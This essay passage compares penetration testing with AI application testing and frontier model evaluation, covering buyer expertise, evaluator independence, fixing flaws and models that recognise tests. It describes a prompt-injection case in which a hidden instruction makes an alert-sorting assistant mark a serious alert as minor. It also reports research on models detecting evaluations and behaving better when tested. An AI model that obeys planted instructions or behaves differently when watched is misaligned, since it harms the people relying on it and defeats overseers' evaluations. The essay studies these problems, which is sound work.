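At the same workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, accepted that AI evaluation could learn from security testing, for example by giving outside testers legal protection. But she thought AI was harder to test than software because models are probabilistic and it is difficult to identify the harm they do or its cause, which also makes the harm difficult to repair.

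Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, mostly recommend borrowing from cybersecurity. They criticize AI testers for concentrating on finished models and neglecting earlier decisions, such as whether a product needs AI. But they concede in their conclusion that security methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and affect society in complex ways.

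A third difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sorted 104 research papers by the risks they examined. In 69, these were risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks the researchers thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. Penetration testers seldom have this problem, because clients rarely dispute that outsiders should be kept out of their customer records.

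The two sides overlap, since three of the researchers behind the 2024 paper also helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They disagree mostly about how much existing security testing practice needs to change. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose changing what counts as a successful attack. They describe an AI assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. An attacker hides an instruction in a document the assistant will read, and the assistant then marks a serious alert as minor. The attack succeeds without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

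Sinha and colleagues define a successful attack as one in which someone can feasibly make the system act against its purpose, which excludes ordinary mistakes. This definition suits application testing, because a company can usually say what its product is for. It suits frontier evaluation less well, since a general-purpose model has no single purpose and evaluators also want to know what it might do when nobody is attacking it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the software itself is the adversary, and suggest that testers treat it somewhat like a disloyal employee.

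### Six conditions in three markets

Even if testers use similar methods, their markets can behave differently. Penetration tests became cheap partly because many buyers couldn't judge them and others only wanted a certificate. The table compares the conditions that affect the quality of a test:

| Condition | Penetration test | AI application test | Frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How many buyers are there?** | Thousands | Potentially thousands | A handful |
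| **Can the buyer judge the test?** | Often not | Often not | Usually, though four developers missed the same fault |
| **Do attackers expose a bad test?** | Sometimes | Obvious errors soon, hidden manipulation perhaps never | Weak safeguards soon, other dangers late or never |
| **Who bears the harm?** | The buyer and its customers | The buyer and its customers | Mostly the public |
| **Can the buyer fix and retest a flaw?** | Usually | Often, by limiting what the product can do | Only partly |
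| **Does the system behave differently when tested?** | Software rarely does, but staff may | It may | It may, and many models can recognise a test |

### Buyers who lack the developer's information

Application testing has a large pool of possible buyers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. Most of these organisations probably don't buy AI tests, but they far outnumber the companies that develop frontier models.

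Gillespie and colleagues point out that smaller companies may turn to specialist testing firms because they can't afford their own red teams. Many of these companies will struggle to judge what they buy. In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, a practitioner admits to building automated tools and having "happily marketed" them as red-teaming. This is one person's account, but it shows how loosely sellers can use the term.

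Much of the information relevant to testing an AI application, such as how the model was trained and which safeguards it has, belongs to a company other than the application buyer. The owner of an ordinary website may not have this problem. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency couldn't provide it completely, credibly or on time, which hampered the audits. A company with a chatbot may likewise be unable to give its tester the documents a good test requires.

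Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could shrink to a "streamlined checklist". Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger and more demanding market. Still, their warning fits what happened to penetration tests under similar conditions. On these two conditions, application testing closely resembles penetration testing, and the lemons model, in which good sellers leave because buyers can't recognise them, applies with little change.

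### What a few expert buyers can and can't do

Frontier developers are much better at judging tests. They employ people who could design an evaluation themselves, and they can give two evaluators the same model and compare the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Developers also buy evaluations repeatedly, so an evaluator that does careless work on one release may not be hired for the next. Their ability to judge tests and their repeat buying are a serious objection to applying the lemons model to frontier evaluation.

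AI developers' expertise has limits, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests showed. An expert can recognise a good test design and still fail to check whether the tester built it correctly. The break-ins showed a failure of supervision, which a developer can correct once it learns about the fault. They don't show that cheap evaluators are driving out good ones.

The small number of buyers also gives testing firms a much stronger reason to avoid unwelcome findings. A firm with 200 clients of equal size loses 0.5% of its income if one leaves, while a firm with four loses 25%. The second firm has even more reason to avoid an unwelcome finding if it thinks the other three clients will hear about it.

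An evaluator funded by donors can still lose its access, a risk that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also describes. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about AI's risks. This may lead an evaluator to overlook a danger even if nobody asks them to.

Developers can also test many versions of a model in private and publish the most flattering result. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The same paper simulated a market in which the evaluator depends on developers for income, but the results were mixed and some came from only two runs, so they are weak evidence either way.

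Credit ratings show why an expert buyer doesn't solve this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank could go to another agency if the first refused to give the top rating. The banks presumably knew more about their securities than investors did, but this didn't protect the investors, who relied on the ratings. A frontier developer may be just as able to judge evaluators, and may use that ability to choose a lenient one.

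The comparison is inexact because there are few respected frontier evaluators, and if a developer suddenly stopped working with METR, journalists and other researchers would probably ask why. That protects a well-known evaluator somewhat, but it does much less for a new firm or one whose work was never made public.

Having few buyers therefore eases the quality problem but worsens the independence problem. A poor frontier evaluation is probably more likely to be too narrow, or to omit an important finding, than to be a hasty scan.

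### Who learns that a test was bad

A buyer can sometimes discover that a test was bad when an attacker uses a flaw the tester missed. There is little systematic evidence on how often this happens with AI, but individual cases suggest that the frequency depends on the kind of flaw.

Customers notice some application failures quickly, and anyone who had tested Air Canada's chatbot could have learned from the passenger's case. The attack on the alert-sorting assistant is much harder to notice because the servers look normal and the only symptom is a warning that never reaches the staff.

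People who enjoy jailbreaking chatbots check frontier models' safeguards for free, and many post their successes online. Tests for dangerous capabilities get no similar check, because a criminal who gets useful help from a model has good reason to keep quiet. Even victims may not know they were attacked, as Anthropic found when it contacted the organisations its models had broken into.

The harm also falls on different people. Sinha and colleagues observe that cyber red teams mainly consider harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, while AI can also damage users' mental health or help someone attack a third party. A company with a faulty chatbot shares the harm with its customers, as a shop does when card data is stolen, but a frontier developer may bear only a tiny part of the harm its model causes.

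Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only against imminent catastrophic risks, such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The highest penalty for a single violation of the Illinois law is $3 million, or 0.3% of that $1 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost a developer far more, but victims would first have to trace the harm to its model.

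### Repairs that lower the odds

A programmer can usually repair an ordinary software flaw with a small change. On the invented retailer's order pages, the programmer would add a check that each order belongs to the customer requesting it. The tester can then enter another customer's order number and see whether the page still shows the order.

AI flaws often have no permanent fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of small changes to an image that make a model misidentify it, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. They point out that computer systems also have permanent flaws. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and neither does the insecure system that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add layers of defence to make new ones harder.

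Application testers can recommend the same approach. If a chatbot can't reliably ignore hidden instructions, its owner can stop it from sending money or require an employee to approve each payment. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list several such defences, which limit the damage without making the model more reliable. A tester can check a restriction on payments as easily as any other software control.

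Checking a change to the model takes longer. Suppose a jailbreak used to work one time in 20, and the developer says it now works less than one time in 100. If each attempt is independent, a tester needs 299 failed attempts in a row to support that claim with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Even then, the result covers only that jailbreak, and a slightly different one may still work.

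If testers find that a model knows too much about, say, biological weapons, a frontier developer can filter requests or restrict who uses the model, but it can't take back an open model once it has published it. Frontier developers also often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. For an application's owner, a new version of the underlying model can make last month's test out of date.

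Feffer and colleagues examined six early red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, but no developer withheld its model as a result. The developers described remedies, but often in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. The researchers thought internal testers might hesitate to recommend stopping a release, while external testers usually lacked the power to stop one.

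### Models that recognise a test

A website's order page treats a penetration tester like any other customer unless a programmer deliberately makes it respond differently to testers. A language model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model questions about which kind it was reading. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The newest Anthropic model in the study was Opus 4.6, so its successors may do better.

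This measures what models can do when asked directly, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they then change their behaviour. Li and colleagues cite other research that gives some reason for concern. In one set of experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in a test in up to a third of runs. In other studies, altering the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness also changed safety-related behaviour.

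Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. An evaluator would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it expected real consequences.

The effect probably varies with the model and the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which form of awareness they measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models can think about a test in several ways, which affect their behaviour differently. A high score for recognising tests is therefore a reason to check a model's behaviour more carefully, but only weak evidence that the model is deceiving anyone.

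Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, should matter less when testers imitate attackers. A real jailbreak attempt looks much like a test of one, so a model that becomes cautious when it detects either will resist both. Evaluation awareness matters more when evaluators want to know how a model behaves during ordinary work. That is a central question in frontier evaluation, and increasingly one for companies that give AI agents access to their own systems.

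Penetration testing has a human version of this problem. Security staff who know about a test may watch their screens more closely that week, so the organisers of threat-led tests keep them secret from the defenders. AI evaluators can similarly try to make their tests look more like real work, but a model that has learned to spot the differences may still notice. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use. For a frontier model, most of those records belong to the developer, so evaluators depend on the company they are examining for access.
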